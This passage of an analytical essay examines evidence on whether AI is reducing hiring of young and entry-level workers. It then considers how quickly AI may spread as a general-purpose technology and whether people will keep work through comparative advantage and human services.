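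Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less affected by interest rates. Employment responds most to interest rates in work such as construction, which has little exposure to AI. The gap for young workers also appears both in occupations that are sensitive to interest rates and in those that are not. This answers the objection only partly, because the measure of sensitivity comes from changes in interest rates before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make or build things. It may therefore miss the effect of the 2022 increases on software companies and consultancies.

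When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for everything that affected a whole firm, the decline for exposed young workers became noticeable only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. A start in 2024 is also more plausible if AI is the cause, since few companies could have reorganised their recruitment within weeks of ChatGPT's release. However, this stricter test became less reliable after the researchers improved their data in 2026, because its results still pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the model.

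They also argue that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A delayed effect could explain some of this, because the number of young workers keeps falling for years after a single cut in hiring. In the example of the 1,000 juniors, though, most of the fall comes in the first two years, and the fourth year accounts for less than a tenth of the total. In the payroll data, four of the 19 points of the gap appeared between July 2025 and June 2026, more than three years after rates began to rise. A delayed effect of the 2022 rate rises would not easily produce that much. However, rates have not returned to their old level, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still names them as a reason for employers' caution.

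Remote work is another possible explanation. Beginners learn by watching colleagues, which is harder from home, so companies with many remote staff may prefer people who already know the work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work removed much of the link between AI exposure and the hiring of beginners. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll records, the link remained. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and the two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by type of role and the other by age, so the disagreement may be due to the data as much as to the economy.

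Interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring probably started the decline, but they explain its later course less well. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen ask whether AI is the cause and write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

### Recent graduates

If employers have stopped hiring for entry-level office jobs, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in the summer of 2026. They thought this might be the first summer in which workplaces used enough AI for the effect to show. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in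 education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 only with earlier summers.

They found no significant increase compared with the previous four summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for work. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Comparing occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was related to the availability of remote work.

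*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into industries that pay less. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that graduates in computer science and related fields face a job market as hard as that of a major recession.

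Both results can be true. If the most exposed subjects produced a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which a general survey could easily miss. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers average earnings but does not raise the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu's evidence is strong against a general crisis for graduates, but it does little to rule out a loss of good first jobs in a few fields.

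Unemployment among exposed workers of all ages also shows little sign of disruption. Brookings reports that Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found a smaller rise in unemployment among workers in more exposed occupations than among others. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they saw tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Anthropic sells the technology, though their result agrees with findings by researchers elsewhere.

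In 2025, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the American economy had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after computers and the internet entered offices. This comparison would show millions of people leaving office work, but not a company that employs as many programmers as before and now recruits only experienced ones.

### Missing office jobs and rising productivity

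The monthly jobs report shows little hiring but no mass unemployment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Yet unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and among people over 25 with a degree it had fallen from 2.9 to 2.4 percent. If AI were putting large numbers of experienced office workers out of a job, the rate for people with degrees should have risen.

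However, unemployment fell because fewer people were looking for jobs, so the fall makes the job market look stronger than it was. The share of adults in work also fell over the year, from 59.6 to 59.3 percent, and the share either working or looking for work fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. An ageing population explains some of the drop in people looking for jobs, and the report gives no reason to attribute the drop to AI.

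*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. Since April 2023 white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The missing workers, according to the report, are "not being hired in the first place".

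The 1.5 million shortfall, unlike the counted fall of 700,000, depends on how the earlier trend is extended. Assuming that white-collar employment would have grown a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 removes more than a third of the shortfall. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes. Its evidence on beginners is more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while in the wider economy it had hardly changed.

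In early November the Financial Times compiled figures on productivity and employment in the industries that use AI most. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes the analysis and adds its own. The financial researcher Eric Basmajian calculated that output per worker in information, professional services and finance had grown by about 5 percent a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose from 0.9 percent to 1.4 percent a year between the same periods. The three industries provide about 15 percent of jobs and a quarter of private output.

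In the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data processing, output rose by 35 percent between late 2022 and the spring of 2026 while employment fell by 10 percent, so output per job rose by half. In Bessen's terms, demand grew quickly but more slowly than productivity, so the number of jobs fell. AI can explain only part of the increase in output per job, because productivity in this sector had been growing by almost 7 percent a year long before ChatGPT. That trend alone would have raised output per job by about a quarter, and the actual level was about 19 percent above the trend.

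Productivity also rises when a company dismisses people it should never have hired. John Burn-Murdoch, who wrote the Financial Times analysis, points out that the change began in 2022, when interest rates rose and companies did not yet have AI agents. He adds that it hardly appears in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where companies can buy the same AI. In *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, Wilkins (2026) nevertheless presents the data as the link between AI and the weak job market that researchers had been looking for.

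Economists at Goldman Sachs found that, outside manufacturing, American industries that rely more on AI have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. This is a correlation, and the estimated effect is small. Over three months, employment in the most exposed industries ran about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend, and hiring to build facilities for AI roughly offset the shortfall. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of the evidence up to June, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the effects on employment so far as small and mixed, with some impact on beginners and on a few narrow occupations.

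Companies' own explanations suggest a larger effect. American employers blamed AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21 percent of the total and more than they attributed to any other reason, according to the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But an employer that has lost customers or hired too many people may prefer to say it is adopting AI. Speaking about the claimed effect, Elena Magrini, an economist at the data company Lightcast, told the publication Human Resources Director, "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

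Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new jobs building data centres. The two figures can't simply be weighed against each other, because the layoffs leave out people whom companies decided not to hire, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. Dismissed call-centre workers are also seldom qualified to install electrical cables.

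The limited disruption to employment so far could be temporary. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, wrote that "automation-related labor disruption is quite cyclical", meaning that companies tend to automate and cut staff when the economy weakens. There has been no recession since 2022, so data from this period cannot show how employers with AI would behave in one.

### Software, customer service and translation

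Software development is the clearest case of a change in hiring, but the cause is especially hard to identify. Programmers were among the first to use generative AI heavily, but technology companies also hired many people during the pandemic, and a 2022 change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the steep fall in employment of young developers to several factors. When they exclude all computer occupations, the gap for young workers in the remaining occupations is almost unchanged, so programmers alone do not account for the wider decline.

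Huang's prediction that cheaper code would lead companies to hire more engineers has so far not come true for beginners. The information sector's output grew by 35 percent, which suggests he was right that demand would grow, but employment there fell by 10 percent. However, the sector includes many jobs besides programming, and many programmers work in other sectors.

Customer service shows the same division by age. In payroll records for 2021 to 2026 reproduced by SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, employment of young customer service representatives falls after the release of ChatGPT, while employment of older ones stays fairly stable or grows. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Goldman Sachs strategist Sarah Dong also lists customer service among the industries that AI is hurting, along with marketing,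 graphic design and technology. Hinton's forecast for call centres fits the fall among beginners but, so far, not the stability among older staff. Experienced agents may be handling the difficult calls while software deals with the simple ones. If so, their numbers depend on how many difficult calls there are and whether the software learns to answer those too.

Translators are harder to track because so many are self-employed, and payroll records cover only employees. The study that found freelance translators losing business after ChatGPT covered only one online platform. A translator who loses orders there may find clients elsewhere, or may stay in the occupation and earn less. Official statistics would not count either outcome as a lost job, so employment figures could look stable while translators' incomes fell.

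### Exposure scores and data on adoption

An exposure score describes an occupation, not an employer, so all accountants have the same score whether their firm uses AI for everything or has banned it. Exposed occupations also have more graduates, more remote work and higher pay, so anything else that affected jobs with these traits after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. Using a different score does not solve this problem, because the scores are mostly high for the same office jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives and found similar declines in employment for young workers.

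Researchers also cannot compare cities with and without the technology, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for dial telephones, because ChatGPT became available across the United States on a single day.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much people there use Claude relative to the size of the labour force. In the states with the most use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 percent. The fall was smallest in the states with the least use. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the decline, but states that use Claude heavily may also have more technology companies, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

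Comparing the same occupation at firms that have and have not adopted AI gives better evidence of whether AI is the cause. ADP's records cannot be used for this because they do not identify firms. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements instead, and found that fewer people were entering junior positions. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' answers about their use of chatbots to official records of their hours and earnings. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found effects of less than one percent. The Danish evidence is better than most because it combines data on actual use with reliable records, but it covers a small country and a period when AI could do much less than it can now.

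Data on AI adoption can also mislead. A growing company may be more willing to try new software, which would make AI look good for employment, while a company in trouble may buy it to cut costs. Executives can also overestimate AI's effects. In a survey reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), they said AI had raised productivity mainly through new products and higher demand, and less through cutting costs, but measured productivity had risen less than they believed. The firm studies don't all agree, either. Fairlie and Wu count *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) among the research that finds limited effects or other explanations for young people's difficulties.

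Even a perfect comparison of firms with and without AI could give the wrong total effect on employment. A firm without AI may stop hiring trainees because it expects to buy the software next year, and it would then look no different from a firm that already has it. A firm that adopts AI may also grow at a rival's expense, as in the earlier example of two firms, which would make AI appear to increase employment.

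## General-purpose technologies and the speed at which they spread

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, four years of employment data are too few to show much. The fifth premise of the radiology argument is that AI will spread that slowly, which would give workers and employers time to adjust.

The speed at which a technology spreads greatly affects how many workers are dismissed. Suppose that 100 people work in an occupation, 5 percent of them retire or leave each year, and machines eventually take over 40 percent of the work while demand stays the same. If the change takes twenty years, 64 of the original workers leave on their own, so employers can reduce the workforce to 60 without dismissals and still recruit at least 24 beginners. If it takes four years, only about 19 leave on their own, and employers dismiss about 21 others.

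### The three properties

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, proposed that a few key technologies drive whole eras of economic growth. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and, in their own time, semiconductors and computers. In their account, such technologies have three properties: many industries use them, they have room to keep improving, and they make research and development more productive in the industries that use them. Small electric motors, for instance, made it worth inventing the household washing machine, and washing machine sales gave motor makers a reason to improve the motors.

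Businesses in every part of the economy already use AI, but some sectors use it much more than others. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail had used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 52 percent of firms using AI applied it to sales and marketing, 45 percent to strategy and 41 percent to information technology. Most of these firms have so far limited AI to a few parts of their business, with 57 percent using it in three business functions or fewer.

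AI has improved most visibly in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Progress elsewhere has been slower. Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a model able to solve such problems still cannot do a video editor's job.

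Whether AI makes research more productive in the industries that use it is harder to judge. Mathematics is again the best example. Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" over 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent six months earlier, but Anthropic makes the technology, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were thinking of the industries that use it. The evidence is weaker for open-ended research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote by themselves. AI therefore clearly has the first two properties and, at least in some fields, the third.

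### Image classifiers as a single application

The tools that radiology departments bought over the past decade fail the first test, which is use across many industries. A program that finds blood clots in lung scans can't check a contract, and nobody outside medicine has a use for it. It may improve when its maker retrains it, and it may prompt a few further inventions in hospitals.

Deep learning, the method behind the program, has uses almost everywhere. It is related to the program as electricity is to the X-ray tube. Someone who studied X-ray tubes in 1910 could have learned a good deal about how hospitals adopt an electrical device, but almost nothing about how electric motors would change factory work.

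We can therefore learn from radiology about one kind of application, the specialised tool in a licensed profession. Each tool needs its own approval, contract and connection to the hospital's computers. An office whose staff already have a general chatbot on their phones faces few of these delays, so the slow spread of clot detectors is poor evidence about how fast AI will spread through offices.

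Radiology's experience is still some evidence of how AI will affect other occupations. A general-purpose technology affects employment only through its applications, and these will face many of the same obstacles in banks, courts and airlines as they did in hospitals. The newer models that draft a whole radiology report are also closer to the general technology than the old classifiers were, so radiology's next ten years may be a better guide to other occupations than its last ten.

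### Why electric motors took forty years

The standard account of slow adoption is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which the economic historian Paul David published in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. At the turn of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920, which is when manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly.

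David's explanation was the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to the machines. Machines had to stand near the shaft, and factories had several floors so that one engine could drive all the machines. The first owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

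The large gains came when every machine had its own electric motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor, and stop one without stopping the others. But this layout required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still made money. Engineers and managers also had to learn to design and run the new factories.

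Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also describe a coordination problem. The makers of a technology don't know what its users will invent, and the users don't know how good the technology will become, so both invest less than they would if they could plan together, and innovation on both sides is "too little, too late". Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg model the consequences in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In their model, output and productivity grow slowly, or even fall, until enough complementary equipment and knowledge exist, and fast growth begins only afterwards.

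Much present use of AI resembles the single large motor. An employee drafts the same report a little faster, and it then goes through the same approvals. Bonney and colleagues found some evidence that redesign matters for employment. Employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into their business functions and invested in changing their operations. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not associated with lower employment once the researchers controlled for the other two factors. These are correlations, and only 2 percent of firms using AI said it had led them to cut jobs. If the pattern holds, figures from before firms reorganise will understate AI's eventual effect on employment.

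*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compared electricity with information technology and found that electricity was adopted more broadly, while the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era. Most offices already have the computers and internet connection that AI needs, an advantage neither earlier technology had at the start.

### Investment that statistics miss

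Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson drew on this history in their argument about measurement, which they call the productivity J-curve. They wrote that general-purpose technologies require "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" and a rethinking of how production is organised (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2019). A company that reorganises its work and retrains its staff creates something of lasting value, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output.

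For example, a company has 100 workers who produce $10 million worth of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop their ordinary work to redesign the company's procedures around AI. In the third year they return, and the company produces $11.5 million.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on ordinary work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers on the redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
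| Output that statisticians count | $10m | $9m | $11.5m |
| Investment that they miss | 0 | $1m a year | 0 |
| Yearly cost of the missed capital | 0 | 0 | $0.5m |
| Measured change in productivity since the start | – | −10% | +15% |
| Actual change since the start | – | 0 | +10% |

In the first two years, the workers are as productive as before, but statistics miss a tenth of what they produce, so measured productivity falls by a tenth. In the third year, statistics exaggerate the gain because statisticians count no yearly cost for the redesign. If the company had bought a $2 million machine instead, they would have counted its wear and financing as a cost, here a quarter of its price each year. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs too high, roughly in the shape of a J. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to computer hardware and software in the United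 States, they estimated that productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level.

The argument weakens the case against AI based on poor productivity figures in its early years, but it can also be used to excuse real failures. A company that wastes two years on a useless redesign shows the same dip in measured productivity as one whose redesign will pay off, and nobody can tell them apart until the third year.

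*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent on average, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' firms could be at the bottom of the J-curve, or the executives could simply believe what the sellers of AI have told them.

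### A forecast made in 2024

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used the task model to predict how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Here productivity means total factor productivity, the part of output that does not come from using more labour or capital. The formula is

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

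Acemoglu took about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value, to be exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggested a saving of 27 percent on labour. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on them was about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives an overall saving of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year. With the extra investment that AI would attract, GDP would gain about 1 percent, according to Brown, who contrasts this with a Goldman Sachs prediction of 7 percent for the world economy.

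The result depends heavily on inputs that were uncertain at the time. Each middle row in the table below changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Gain in productivity over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| Saving on labour of 50% instead of 27% | 1.2% |
| 50% of exposed tasks profitable instead of 23% | 1.4% |
| 50% of all tasks exposed instead of 20% | 1.7% |
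| All three changes | 6.7% |

Doubling any of the inputs doubles the gain, so the input that matters most is the one most likely to be far off. That is probably the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate. Acemoglu took his figure of 23 percent from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which counted the cost of building a separate system for each task. His forecast for AI as a whole therefore relies on cost estimates for the same kind of tools used in radiology. Trying a general model on a new task costs far less, which should make many more tasks profitable to automate. The estimated share of tasks exposed to AI may also be too low by now, since the ratings behind it date from 2023.

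No statistic measures the share of tasks that AI now does profitably, so the forecast can only be compared with broader figures. Since late 2022, output per worker in the three industries that use AI most has grown about 2.8 percentage points a year faster than before. These industries produce a quarter of private output, so the acceleration adds roughly 0.7 points a year to growth in the private economy, or about 2.5 percent over three and a half years. If AI caused two-fifths of this acceleration, it has already delivered the 1 percent of GDP that Acemoglu expected by 2034. It may have caused much less, as Burn-Murdoch's comparison with Europe suggests. The 1.4 percent gain that the executives expect in three years would also exceed the forecast, so the forecast looks low, but there isn't yet enough evidence to reject it.

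Acemoglu's formula leaves out AI's effect on research. *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that his paper dismisses this effect, which could double the growth rate of productivity. If productivity normally grows by 1 percent a year, doubling that rate for ten years would raise it by about 10 percent, fifteen times the gain Acemoglu forecasts. His forecast is therefore best read as an estimate of what firms save by automating existing tasks, and it would be a poor guide if AI makes many discoveries.

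### How many firms use AI

According to the newest official figures, 25.0 percent of American businesses with employees used AI in the second half of October 2026, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates both numbers from a Census Bureau survey. Other surveys have produced very different estimates.

| Who or what uses AI | Date | Share |
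|---|---|---|
| Businesses with employees | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Businesses with employees | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Businesses with at least 250 staff | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Businesses, weighted by number of staff | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Workers, generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers, generative AI for work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| Workers' employers, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
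| Businesses in the Ramp index that pay for AI | September 2026 | over 50% |

In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) attributes most of the differences between surveys to what each one counts. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, and a survey of firms gives each firm equal weight regardless of size. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI most, and they make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their company uses AI. The Ramp index, described in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), is based on corporate spending, so it leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software.

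The Census Bureau's series on AI use has two breaks. Until November 2025, the survey asked businesses only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and the share reporting use rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent. It jumped to about 18 percent when the Bureau began to ask about any business function (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, after an executive order, the survey began to call the technology "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The second change seems to have had little effect, since the share was 24.6 percent just before it and 24.2 percent just after.

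Between the two breaks, adoption grew by about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, half of all businesses would use AI by late 2029. Firms have become better at predicting their own use. According to TechInformed, in 2023 they expected much faster growth than they achieved, but by late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

If half of all firms use AI by 2029, it will have spread much faster than the electric motor, which took about twenty years to go from under 5 percent of factory power to half. But this comparison overstates AI's progress, because David measured how much of the work motors did, whereas the Census Bureau counts a firm as using AI even if its owner asked a chatbot only one question in two weeks. Firms have barely begun to reorganise work around AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that even executives use it for only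 1.5 hours a week on average, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs will still have to go through years of clinical trials. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. Narayanan and Kapoor described how slowly AI spreads where mistakes are dangerous in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed to a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which had looked accurate to its maker but missed two-thirds of cases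 in practice. One of the signs the tool used to predict sepsis was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics because answers can be checked, and that much AI research is similar because researchers can test whether a new method trains a better model. Once AI does this research, a single year could bring as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the improvements would carry over to other fields, as earlier ones did. Patel cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, probably mostly because of AI.

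The argument is weakest when it moves from research with checkable results to other kinds of work. One critic told Patel that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, because a model can score well on a poor measure without becoming more useful. Patel answered that good general measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. His answer is reasonable for learning ability, but it doesn't show that a model could run a hospital department.

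Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this feedback loop will go so far so soon. The loop requires AI researchers to keep getting much more out of a fixed supply of computing power and data, and Erdil thinks the evidence that they can is too weak. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts it above 50 percent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

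Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is late among these forecasters but far earlier than the history of electricity would suggest, since a forty-year spread like electricity's, counted from the release of ChatGPT, would last until 2062. A student who enters an American medical school in 2026 and becomes a radiologist would finish training in about 2036, four years before Erdil's median date for machines being able to do all of a radiologist's work.

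Patel disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues less than their headlines suggest, because Patel's date is for what AI will be able to do and their view is about what society will do with it. AI could match the best tax lawyers in 2030 and still take another decade to change most law firms. Patel and Kapoor's group mainly disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

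### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, AI can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and teach employees to use them. In the earlier example, ten workers spent two years on the redesign. If AI did nine-tenths of that work cheaply, one worker would be enough, and measured output would dip by about 1 percent instead of 10. New companies could also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that are slow to reorganise.

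How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on the steps it cannot speed up. Suppose adopting AI in some industry would normally take ten years, with six spent on software, redesign and training, and four on trials, permits, contracts and waiting for old equipment to wear out. If AI made the first group of steps ten times faster, adoption would take 4.6 years, and if it made them instant, adoption would still take four.

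Kapoor and colleagues describe the opposite view as one in which superintelligence removes such bottlenecks. They do not regard the remaining four years as fixed either, and ask whether computer simulation or better regulation could speed up drug testing. Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

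That is probably right for the economy as a whole, but some occupations have far more steps that AI cannot speed up than others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients before software may read a scan alone. A software company can change how it writes code within weeks, and a call centre can start by sending a tenth of its calls to a machine and raise that to half within a month if customers do not complain. Programmers and call-centre agents could therefore have much less time to adjust than radiologists have had.

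## Whether people keep the remaining tasks and the new ones

More time to adjust helps workers only if they can find other work. When telephone companies installed dial equipment, young women became typists and waitresses instead of operators, and telephone switches could not do those jobs. The sixth premise of the radiology argument is that people will likewise keep the tasks AI cannot do and take on the new tasks that appear. The premise held for earlier machines because each could do only a few things. AI learns from examples, so it might learn a new job as quickly as the people who need that job after losing their old one.

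### Comparative advantage and the two-dollar hour

The oldest reason to expect that people will always have work is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Ricardo argued that a country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything still gains from trade if it specialises in what it is least bad at. People and AI could divide work in the same way.

Suppose that in an hour a person can write one report or answer four customer letters, while an AI system can write 20 reports or answer 40 letters. The AI is faster at both, but in the six minutes it needs to answer four letters, it could have written two reports. The person gives up only one report to answer the same letters. More work therefore gets done if the person answers letters and the AI writes reports. The person's hour still has some use as long as there is too little computing to do everything people want.

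Comparative advantage determines which work the person does, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. In the example, if the AI system rents for $20 an hour, the six minutes it needs to answer the letters cost $2. If it answers them just as well as the person, an employer won't pay the person more than $2 for that hour of work. If the rent falls to $5 an hour, the most the person can earn is 50 cents, and if other uses of computing push the rent up to $400, it is $40.

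It may not guarantee a job either. Paying $2 an hour would be illegal in most rich countries, and few people there would accept it, so many of them would be unemployed instead of badly paid. Supervising a worker also takes resources. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison in which people are to a future AI as ants are to people. We don't employ ants even though our time has other uses, which counts against some people's argument that the AI would still trade with us because its time has other uses.

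Two dollars is a realistic price for some office work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $40 per million output tokens (fragments of words). At that price, $2 buys 50,000 tokens, enough for a short book, although the model uses some of them for reasoning and the input costs extra. The deciding factor is the quality of the result compared with a person's, including the cost of finding and correcting mistakes.

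### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses on farms, and he expected human labour to lose its importance in production in the same way. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules early in the twentieth century and about 3 million in 1960. Earlier machines had not reduced the demand for horses, and railways even increased it, because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations.

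Comparative advantage applied to horses as much as it does to people. A horse in 1950 could still pull a cart, and its work was still worth something. But once a tractor did the work for less than the price of the horse's feed, the farmer had no reason to keep the horse.

Unlike horses, people own machines, vote, and can tax the owners of machines, so they could live well even if their labour were worth little. That is good reason to doubt that people will suffer the fate of horses, but not to expect them to keep their jobs. A better reason to expect that is their versatility. Farm workers could move to factories and then to offices, while horses could not, though versatility is less of an advantage against a machine that is versatile too.

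### Human service and legal responsibility

Some employers will pay a person more than the price of equivalent computing because customers prefer a person or the law requires one.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who advises Anthropic on economics, doubts that the preference for a human touch will protect much work. He thinks enough computing can make up for the absence of a person, and imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child better treatment because a machine provides it.

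This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so where customers pay for the person. People still watch grandmasters play chess, although a phone can beat them all. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100, and AI then raises national income to 1,000. If people spent only 5 percent of that on services they want from other people, those services would bring in 50, compared with the 60 that all workers earned before. Restrepo's model excludes this case because it assumes that some finite amount of computing can replace any work. Nobody knows how large this kind of demand would be, or whether a few stars would earn most of the money.

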